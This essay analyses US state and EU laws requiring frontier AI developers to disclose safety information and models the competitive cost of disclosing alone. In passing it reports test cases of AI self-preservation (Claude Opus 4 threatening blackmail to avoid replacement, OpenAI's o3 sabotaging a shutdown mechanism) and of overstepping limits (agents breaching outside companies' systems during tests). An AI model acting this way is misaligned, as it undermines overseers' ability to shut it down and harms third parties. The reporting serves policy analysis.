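# Mandatory disclosure rules and the competitive cost of sharing AI safety information

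## What safety information is and what the law requires companies to share

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted a law requiring companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to disclose some of what they know about the dangers of those models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which compete for many of the same customers. A company that publishes bad news about its product while its rivals stay silent may lose business to them. One argument for a legal duty to disclose is that it puts every competitor in the same position, but how much of the disadvantage it removes depends on what companies must share and with whom.

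Suppose a developer tests a new model a few weeks before release and finds that it can help a moderately skilled person break into a water company's control software, which that person could not do alone. The model has harmed nobody so far, and nobody outside the developer knows about this ability. The developer could tell the public, including its future customers. It could tell a government agency, which might warn water companies. It could tell other developers, whose models may have the same ability now or within months. Or it could add what safeguards it can and tell nobody.

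### Kinds of information and possible recipients

Safety information is what a developer knows about the dangers of its systems and about its protections against them. The most general kind is the safety framework, a published document on how the developer assesses and manages severe risks from its models. For instance, a framework might set the level of hacking ability at which the developer adds protections or holds back a release. It describes a procedure and reveals little about any one product. Test results, such as the discovery about the water company, are more specific. They cover which tasks the testers set, how often the model succeeded, and whether the safeguards held.

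An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped its developer's control. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an intrusion that an engineer at a water company happened to notice in time.

Some safety information concerns flaws that a developer finds in its own model and that rivals' models may share. For example, a way of wording a request that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's. The remaining kind of safety information is protective methods, such as a filter that catches hacking requests, a way of training a model to refuse them, or a way of guarding the model's weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training) against theft.

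Customers and researchers can use safety information to compare products. A government agency can keep a report confidential, investigate it, and alert people at risk. A rival company can check its own model for a disclosed flaw and fix it. Publishing the information makes it available to all of these groups at once, but also to attackers.

### What the laws require

California's law was the first of the three state laws to take effect, and the other two take most of their vocabulary from it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.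 Most of the duties fall on large developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics listed in the statute, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the protections that apply above them, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The developer largely chooses what it commits to in the framework, but it can be fined for failing to comply.

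Every frontier developer must publish the transparency report at or before the release of each new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in a system card or model card, the technical documents that developers publish alongside new models, and it may redact trade secrets. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

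Companies share other information with the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. Most types of incident count only if harm has actually occurred.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat nearly all of this. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act in a guide to all four regimes, updated on July 28, 2026. The EU Act differs somewhat. METR explains that it binds companies above its computing threshold, and that a Code of Practice spells out one way to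 comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, and must show by other adequate means that it complies.

| Law and source | Covered companies | Information | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | Public: framework and transparency report. Office of Emergency Services: internal-use summaries and incidents | Transparency report: at or before release. Internal-use summaries: every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
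| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, with a more detailed framework and a statement of ownership and contacts | Public, and an office within the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
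| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | As in California | As in California, with an annual independent audit and a statement of ownership and contacts | Public; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; audit summary and redacted report 30 days after the developer receives the report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
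| AI Act and Code of Practice, as METR summarises them | Developers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market; the European AI Office can exempt models above the line and add models below it | Serious incidents; under the Code, also a safety framework and a report on each model | European AI Office; public summaries only where managing the risk requires them | Model report: before the model enters the EU market. Incidents: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

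The European fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. In all three American states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the clauses that set the fines in the table name only large developers. Illinois and New York add a smaller penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current ownership statement; Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) reproduces the New York version.

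The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. According to METR, the European Code requires a company to report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must include a root cause analysis. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved.

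Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. Starting in 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. METR interprets the law as requiring the auditor to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

### How the laws came to resemble one another

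Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose final report appeared in June 2025. SB 53 was the attempt to carry out their recommendations, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls it much narrower than SB 1047. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring it. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York objected that her state's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's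 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also removed a separate test of $100 million in training costs. The preamble of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) takes a phrase from California's, crediting AI with benefits for New Yorkers in "wildfire forecasting and prevention". On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a bill that the Springfield Business Journal describes as modelled on the California and New York laws.

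The copying was easier because the statutes could require a kind of document that companies already produced. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. All three statutes also provide for a national rule by letting a developer meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one.

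### Where the cyberattack finding would go

The developer in the example would have less to report under the American laws than one might expect. Its finding is not a critical safety incident, because the model has harmed nobody. It is also not clearly a catastrophic risk, because the three states count a cyberattack as one only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and here a person directs the work. If the tests also showed that the model could carry out such an attack alone, and on a large enough scale, a large developer would have to summarise the assessment and its results in the transparency report. That report is due at release, and giving the model to outside evaluators does not count as release, so postponing the launch also postpones the public report. During the delay, the state would receive a summary only of catastrophic risks from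 the company's internal use. Throughout, all three statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The European rules apply to the finding more directly. According to METR's summary, the Code covers cyber offence whether or not the model acts unsupervised. Before putting the model on the EU market, a signatory would have to describe the model's capabilities to the AI Office and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public might see a shortened version or nothing.

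None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell a rival. Officials who receive an incident report may share it only within government. In California and Illinois, they may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and in New York, to other governmental bodies. The duties that METR lists under the European Code are owed mainly to the AI Office. Signatories must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents, but METR mentions no duty to notify a competing developer.

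Competitors can read whatever a company publishes. They may also learn something from the anonymised, aggregated incident reports that state offices must prepare each year for lawmakers and governors, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But the published documents contain frameworks and summaries of test results, and no state law requires a developer to share a protective method in usable detail, or to announce a flaw because other companies' models may have it. A developer that wants its rivals to check their own models for the same ability has to warn them voluntarily.

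## What a company loses by disclosing alone

Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes its finding that the model can help someone break into a water company's control software. Its rivals, whose models may have the same ability, publish nothing. Those rivals can then learn from the finding without paying for the research. Customers and journalists may conclude that the developer's model is more dangerous than the others. Regulators and people suing the company can use the disclosure in investigations and lawsuits. Preparing the disclosure also takes staff and time.

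A rule that makes every company disclose would shrink only some of these losses, the ones that arise because rivals don't disclose. Those losses make up the competitive penalty, which is the business a company loses to rivals because it alone discloses.

### Rivals learn for free

To find the flaw, the developer had to hire security specialists, build a copy of the control software, run the model against it many times and study the results. A rival that reads the report can skip most of this work, because it knows what to test for and roughly how. If the report also describes a filter that blocks the dangerous requests, the rival can copy the filter and assign its engineers to features that customers pay for.

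If every developer had to disclose, the company would still give away its findings, but it would receive its rivals' findings in exchange. A company that does about as much safety research as its rivals might lose nothing overall, but one that does far more would still be worse off because it would give away more than it received. Rivals' silence therefore accounts for only part of what such a company loses by disclosing alone.

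The most detailed study of this motive, *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), examines why self-driving car companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond the legal minimum. In 2023 the researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations by video, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Two of the researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. The paper describes all twelve participants as company employees, but its participant table lists three with academic affiliations, including a professor.

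The interviews pointed to two barriers to sharing. The first is that crash data reveals how a company designs its vehicles. A recipient could work out how the company defines a dangerous event, how it built its machine-learning system, where its vehicles tend to fail, and who might be liable for a crash. One engineer explained that a rider struck by a car usually ends up on the ground, so his team had learned to search its recordings for people lying in the road. A competitor with the team's labelled data could probably infer that rule and use it.

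The second barrier is that interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an edge. It was expensive to produce, and one participant's company employed 600 to 700 people just to label data. Another participant said "the data is the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market.

Yet all the participants saw benefits in sharing. One found it absurd that so many test cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The participants also thought their companies could overcome the usual objections, such as privacy, since most companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse, and conclude that they mainly lack a reason to share.

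Twelve interviews can show that a motive exists and how it works, but not how common it is or how much business it protects. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks, which may have favoured people unusually willing to discuss company practices. They acknowledge that the sample is Western and that they did not observe anyone at work. Participants also described what they believed about competition, but nobody checked whether a company that shared its data had lost customers.

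Crash data is also an imperfect comparison for AI safety information. A carmaker can train its software on a rival's crash data to make its cars drive better. A report that a model can attack a water company warns rivals of a danger but does little to improve their products. Methods for protecting against such dangers are more like crash data, particularly when they also make a model more useful.

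AI companies restrict what their researchers publish. In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). The rules cover AI research in general, so they are better evidence of commercial secrecy than of secrecy about danger.

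Secrecy may also make it harder for a company to attract and keep researchers. DeepMind now adds about two researchers or engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly twelve, according to figures from the research group Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules and suggested that the rules may have put off people who want to publish. But rivals were also recruiting hard for the same people, and the timing alone doesn't show whether the rules or the recruiting caused the decline.

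The evidence on unpublished safety research is anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online forum essay, collects remarks from current and former AI lab staff, some of them anonymous. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, also a former employee, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, who still works at OpenAI, replied that the company publishes most of its research on such risks, though he acknowledged that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. A former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish research that describes a problem without offering a solution.

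According to the essay, an Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. A lead researcher there said more recently that staff were generally very free to publish.

Laboratories very likely keep some safety research to themselves, but their reasons are much less clear. Writing a good paper takes time, some findings would help attackers, and some engineering work seems too minor to write up. These ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Commercial motives could explain some of the rest. For example, a company might withhold a protective method it found too expensive to use, because publishing it could draw criticism for leaving it out of its own products.

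### Customers and the press blame the company that reports

A hospital choosing between two AI models reads one developer's report that its model can help with cyberattacks, and finds no such report about the other. The two models may be equally dangerous, but a hurried buyer might assume the second is safer and choose it without asking, as a careful buyer would, whether its developer had run the same test.

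This loss depends almost entirely on rivals staying silent. If the second developer reported the same result, the hospital would have no reason to switch. If every company had to disclose, a company with a worse model would still lose sales, but that loss would come from the model's quality. Buyers might also become warier of AI in general, which would hurt every company.

Anthropic experienced the beginning of this process in May 2025, when it published a 120-page system card with its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, it gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a newer system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. Anthropic released the model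 with stricter protections than it had applied to any earlier model.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recounts headlines that an Anthropic model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, which provoked a backlash on social media. Some commenters said the results made people distrust both the model and Anthropic. Before the model's launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, had told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to press other laboratories to improve.

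Press attention went to the company that had published, but other companies' models also misbehaved in tests. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous capabilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Readers who had seen only Anthropic's report could easily have concluded that such behaviour was unique to Claude.

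Goldman worried that the backlash would make other developers less open. She noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March. Both cases came before the blackmail headlines, so neither can have been a reaction to them. Her article also doesn't report any cancelled contracts or lost sales, so the episode is good evidence of hostile publicity but leaves open whether Anthropic lost any business because of it.

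### Regulators and litigants gain material

A published test result proves that the developer knew about a danger in its model by a certain date. If someone later uses the model to attack a water company, the victims' lawyers can quote the result to argue that the developer released the model anyway. A regulator can also compare the result with the developer's advertisements to judge whether the advertisements misled customers.

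Most of this loss would remain if every company disclosed, because a rival's report does not make the developer's own report less useful in court. But rivals' silence affects how regulators choose their targets. An agency with a small staff may investigate the company whose conduct is easiest to document, and a company that has described its own failure has already provided some of that documentation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written during the events of last summer, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI similarly predicted that companies that offer information will face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary. They offered no data for this, but the following months provided a rough test.

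Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests.

| Company | Incident | Date of acknowledgement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 21 | OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face reported the attack |
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations | July 30 | Anthropic announced it |
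| Meta | Similar incident in a test involving the security firm Irregular | Before September 18 | Meta disclosed it; what prompted the disclosure is unclear |
| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May | September 18 | Google confirmed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date for Anthropic. Arnold and Llerena describe OpenAI's account as voluntary and doubt that any state law required it. But OpenAI probably had less choice than that suggests, because Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

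Google waited longest to disclose, which delayed the bad publicity but did not prevent it. Irregular, which ran the test, told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google made no public statement for about seven weeks, until the newspaper questioned it. It then said that the intrusions had caused no harm and so did not warrant public disclosure, and that the model had stopped each time it detected that the systems were real. Google had nonetheless notified authorities, according to a spokesperson quoted in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

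Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, but it built on a draft from June, according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The first bill is therefore easier to attribute to the disclosure than the second. Both would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so neither would penalise OpenAI in particular for disclosing.

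An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, looks more like a penalty. The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the inquiry with scrutiny of AI security incidents that had previously been secret. The agency later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

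The disclosures probably did not start this inquiry. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites one anonymous person with knowledge of the matter, who said the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI's announcement in July. Other accounts are consistent with this. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the FTC opened the inquiry "this summer", and Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, relays a report that it had been under way for months. The disclosures may still have given the investigators more to ask about, since the subpoenas cover incidents like those the companies had described. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

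The subpoenas fit the prediction that companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny, but there are other possible explanations. The subpoenas went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had announced their incidents in July, and the reports mention none to Google. However, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that noticed and complained publicly, whereas Google's model stopped by itself, according to Google. A News reports that an Anthropic model carried on after suspecting that its target was real. The FTC also plans to send demands to other companies later, according to Engadget. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, the evaluation organisation, as another subject of the inquiry, so the agency is not choosing its subjects only from developers that reported their own incidents.

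OpenAI also faces a lawsuit from eight state attorneys general, who claim that it violated consumer-protection laws. They filed it the day before news of the subpoenas broke. Engadget groups the suit with others about AI safety, but that isn't enough to connect it to the July disclosure.

OpenAI kept publishing after the two bills appeared in Congress and before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. In mid-September it released a framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misbehaviour by its models. Later that month it announced that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites. After July, though, OpenAI may have had less to lose from another disclosure than a company that had not yet admitted anything.

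### Preparing the disclosure takes staff and time

Before the developer can publish its finding about the water company, researchers must write up the test, security staff must remove details that would help attackers, lawyers must check for trade secrets and damaging admissions, and managers must approve the result. Many of these people would otherwise be helping to release the model. A rival that discloses nothing avoids this work and may release its own model sooner.

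If both companies had to disclose, the rival would have to do similar work, so the developer would lose less ground to it. The work would still take staff time, and more of it if the law required more detail. In the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents received, how quickly OpenAI detected the intrusion, and whether there had been earlier warnings. To answer properly, OpenAI's staff would have to reconstruct the episode while also trying to prevent another one.

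The interviews with autonomous-vehicle staff suggest that even assembling the facts can take a lot of work. One manager said his company had no easy way to search its recordings for the twenty situations in which a vehicle struggled most. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, teams at Anthropic weigh the usefulness of publishing a piece of research against the effort involved. Neither source gives a figure for this work in hours or dollars.

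### Why growth in sales does not measure the penalty

Some evidence suggests that openness does a company little harm, or even benefits it. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes safety and reliability as important selling points, especially with corporate customers. Several of the autonomous-vehicle interviewees were more willing to share data with academics, because this would improve their companies' reputations without revealing much to competitors.

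Anthropic has also grown rapidly while continuing to publish unfavourable findings about its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). That is roughly a threefold increase in three months. By the end of July, its annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

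The argument that safety is a selling point isn't backed by sales data, and it applies mainly to good news. A company can advertise that its model refuses dangerous requests and still lose customers when it reports that the model blackmailed someone in a test. If safety does attract customers, the company also has a reason to keep its best protective methods secret, because they no longer set its product apart once rivals copy them.

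Anthropic's revenue shows only what the company earned after disclosing. Calculating the penalty requires knowing how much more it would have earned if its rivals had also disclosed. Suppose revenue tripled but would have grown 3.3-fold in that case. The penalty would then be about 9 percent of the revenue Anthropic could have had, or more than $6 billion a year at its July revenue level, and its growth would still look very strong. A fall in revenue would be just as hard to interpret, since it might come from a weak product or a competitor's price cut.

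Developers' sales records would help most. They would show which contracts a company lost after an unfavourable disclosure, which rivals won them, and whether the buyers mentioned the disclosure. Researchers could compare these losses with those of a company that kept quiet about a similar flaw, if that flaw later became known.

Without using confidential records, researchers could run an experiment that asks people who buy software for large companies to choose between two AI products. Some buyers would see a bad test result for only one product, and others would see comparable results for both. If buyers chose that product less often when only its maker reported, the difference would estimate the part of the penalty that comes from customers, though people may choose differently when spending real money.

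Researchers would need different data to measure the other losses. To value what rivals learn for free, they would need to know how quickly rivals adopted a published safeguard and how much work it saved them. To measure the burden of preparing a disclosure, they would need the staff hours spent and the length of any delay to a product's release. To measure legal exposure, they would need a list of comparable incidents, including some that became public only through journalists or whistleblowers, and a record of which companies the authorities pursued. The four developers that acknowledged intrusions in the summer of 2026 are too few for that comparison, and their incidents differed too much in severity.

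## The case that a common duty removes the penalty

Supporters of disclosure mandates argue that a company can be open about its models' dangers without losing business if its rivals must be open too. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It wrote that developers of increasingly powerful models might scale back their safety and disclosure programs to compete without the bill, which would let them compete on "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

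Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave the same reason. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, his office described SB 53 as writing into law the commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, "to establish a level playing field". The California Legislature wrote in the statute's findings that greater transparency can advance competition as well as accountability and public trust.

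Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at insurers, who can't price AI risks without records of what has gone wrong. They want companies to report some incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots and airlines do. But they doubt that persuasion would get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They conclude that some mandated disclosure "will likely be necessary".

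Their formal recommendations are narrower than this argument. They ask governments to require reports of severe incidents and also propose a voluntary, anonymised database. Reporting would apparently stay voluntary for most near misses, although these are the events they expect companies to hide.

The supporters also have their own interests. Anthropic had already published a safety framework and system cards, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a company that had published neither. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from better incident data. His co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, though according to the paper only he necessarily endorses every claim in it. These interests are a reason to work out what each company would gain and lose, though they don't make the argument wrong.

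### Why both companies stay silent

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that AI companies could face this problem over safety. If one company cuts its safety work to release a model sooner, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs. They end up in roughly the same competitive positions, but with riskier products. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. They were writing about investment in safety generally, but disclosure can create the same kind of problem.

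Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found that their models can help someone attack a water company. The payoffs below show, in arbitrary units, how much better or worse off each developer would be than if both stayed silent.

- Disclosing costs a company *c* = 1 in staff time and legal exposure, whatever its rival does.
- It teaches the rival something worth *s* = 2, such as how to test for the flaw.
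- If the rival stays silent, business worth *r* = 3 moves from the discloser to the rival. This is the competitive penalty.

| | B discloses | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −4, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −4 by disclosing. If B discloses, A gets 5 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing. Either way, A does better by 4 if it stays silent, and so does B. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would get 1 if both disclosed.

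The difference of 4 is *r* + *c*. A silent company avoids the cost of disclosing, and it either wins business from an open rival or avoids losing business to a silent one. The value of what the companies learn, *s*, does not affect the choice, because A receives B's findings whether or not it publishes its own.

Trust doesn't solve the problem either. Askell and colleagues calculate whether a company should cooperate by weighting each payoff by the probability that the other company cooperates. In many situations, a company has more reason to cooperate when it is more confident that its rival will, but that isn't true here. Even if A is certain that B will disclose, A still gains 4 by staying silent.

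This calculation treats disclosure as a single decision, but developers release models repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that interact repeatedly can reward openness and punish silence, so a one-round example is probably too pessimistic. Suppose A and B agree to disclose with every release, and each will stop disclosing for good if the other breaks the agreement. A company earns 1 per release if it keeps the agreement, or 5 once and nothing afterwards if it breaks it. If a company values a payoff one release from now at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today, keeping the agreement is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5 only if *d* is above 0.8.

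Companies that expect to compete for years might meet this condition without any law. However, each would have to notice when the other broke the agreement. B can see whether A has published a report, but it can't easily see whether A left out a bad test result. Future disclosures also matter less in a fast-moving race. If A thinks the next model could give it a lasting lead, it has little reason to worry about what B will disclose afterwards.

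### How a fine changes the choice

A mandate lets the state punish silence, so that the companies don't have to do it themselves. Suppose that a company which fails to disclose pays a fine *F* with probability *p*. Its expected fine is *p* × *F*. Complying pays only if this is more than the company gains by staying silent:

*p* × *F* > *r* + *c* = 4

If the state catches only one silent company in four, the fine must be more than four times what a company gains by staying silent, which here means above 16.

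The condition still contains *r*, even though the mandate is meant to eliminate the competitive penalty. Once both companies disclose, neither loses business to a silent rival. But a company that secretly breaks the rule can still win that business, so the state needs a larger expected fine to offset the temptation.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table applies them to the example, first without a law and then with an expected fine of 5, just enough to make disclosure the better choice.

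| Factor | Without a law | With an expected fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: confidence that the other company will cooperate | Low, because silence pays | Higher, because silence no longer pays |
| Shared upside: a large gain if both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Low exposure: a small loss from cooperating alone | −4 | −4, but less likely to happen |
| Low advantage: a small gain from exploiting the other's cooperation | 5 | 0 |
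| Shared downside: a large loss if neither cooperates | 0 | −5 |

The fine directly changes the last two rows, the two that Askell and colleagues associate with government regulation. These changes increase A's trust in B. Whatever A thinks of B's character, A can expect B to disclose because B would lose money by hiding something.

The fine does not change the payoff two companies get when both disclose. That payoff is the same whether they disclose by law or by agreement, so whether they benefit from the law depends on *s* and *c*.

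### Who gains from the rule

Suppose disclosing costs 3 instead of 1, perhaps because lawyers can use the report against the company that wrote it. If both companies disclose, each gains 2 from the other's findings and pays 3, so each ends up at −1, worse off than if neither had disclosed. The expected fine would also have to exceed 6 to make them comply, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine itself would have to exceed 24.

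A mandate therefore removes *r* but not *c*. Compared with everyone staying silent, two similar companies gain from the rule only if *s* is greater than *c*. The phrase "level playing field" accurately describes the removal of *r*, but removing *r* doesn't guarantee that the companies will be better off than if everyone had stayed silent.

Anthropic evidently believes that *s* is large. In its endorsement, it wrote that sharing safety research and documenting its tests, including through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, strengthens its work. It asked for a law that would require more detail about tests and safeguards than SB 53 does. More detail would raise *s*, since rivals would learn more, but it would also raise *c*. Current state laws mainly require frameworks and summaries, so rivals probably learn fairly little from one another.

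The comparison also changes if one company already discloses. Suppose A publishes and B does not, so A is at −4 and B at 5. A mandate moves both to 1, so A gains 5 and B loses 4. On these numbers, A would campaign for the law and B would oppose it, even though each would prefer both companies disclosing to neither disclosing.

The politics of SB 53 looked somewhat like this. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). CEQA is a California environmental law that has led to long court battles over building projects. But the companies differed less than this example suggests, because OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks and system cards. Albergotti also attributes the industry's opposition to fear that the bill would lead to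 harsher rules later, a motive unrelated to *r*, *s* or *c*.

The example has so far assumed that the two models are equally dangerous. If B's model is more dangerous, customers who read both reports should still move to A. Suppose that *c* is 1 again and that business worth 4 moves from B to A when both companies disclose. A then gets 5 and B gets −3. A well-designed mandate removes the penalty for candour but should still let B lose business for having the more dangerous model, because that loss gives B a reason to make its model safer.

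It also gives B more reason to hide. If A discloses, B can stay silent and get 5 instead of −3, so the expected fine has to exceed 8. At a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine has to be above 32, twice the threshold when the models were equally safe. A fine large enough to make an average company comply may therefore be too small to make the company whose information matters most comply.

### Benefits to people outside the companies

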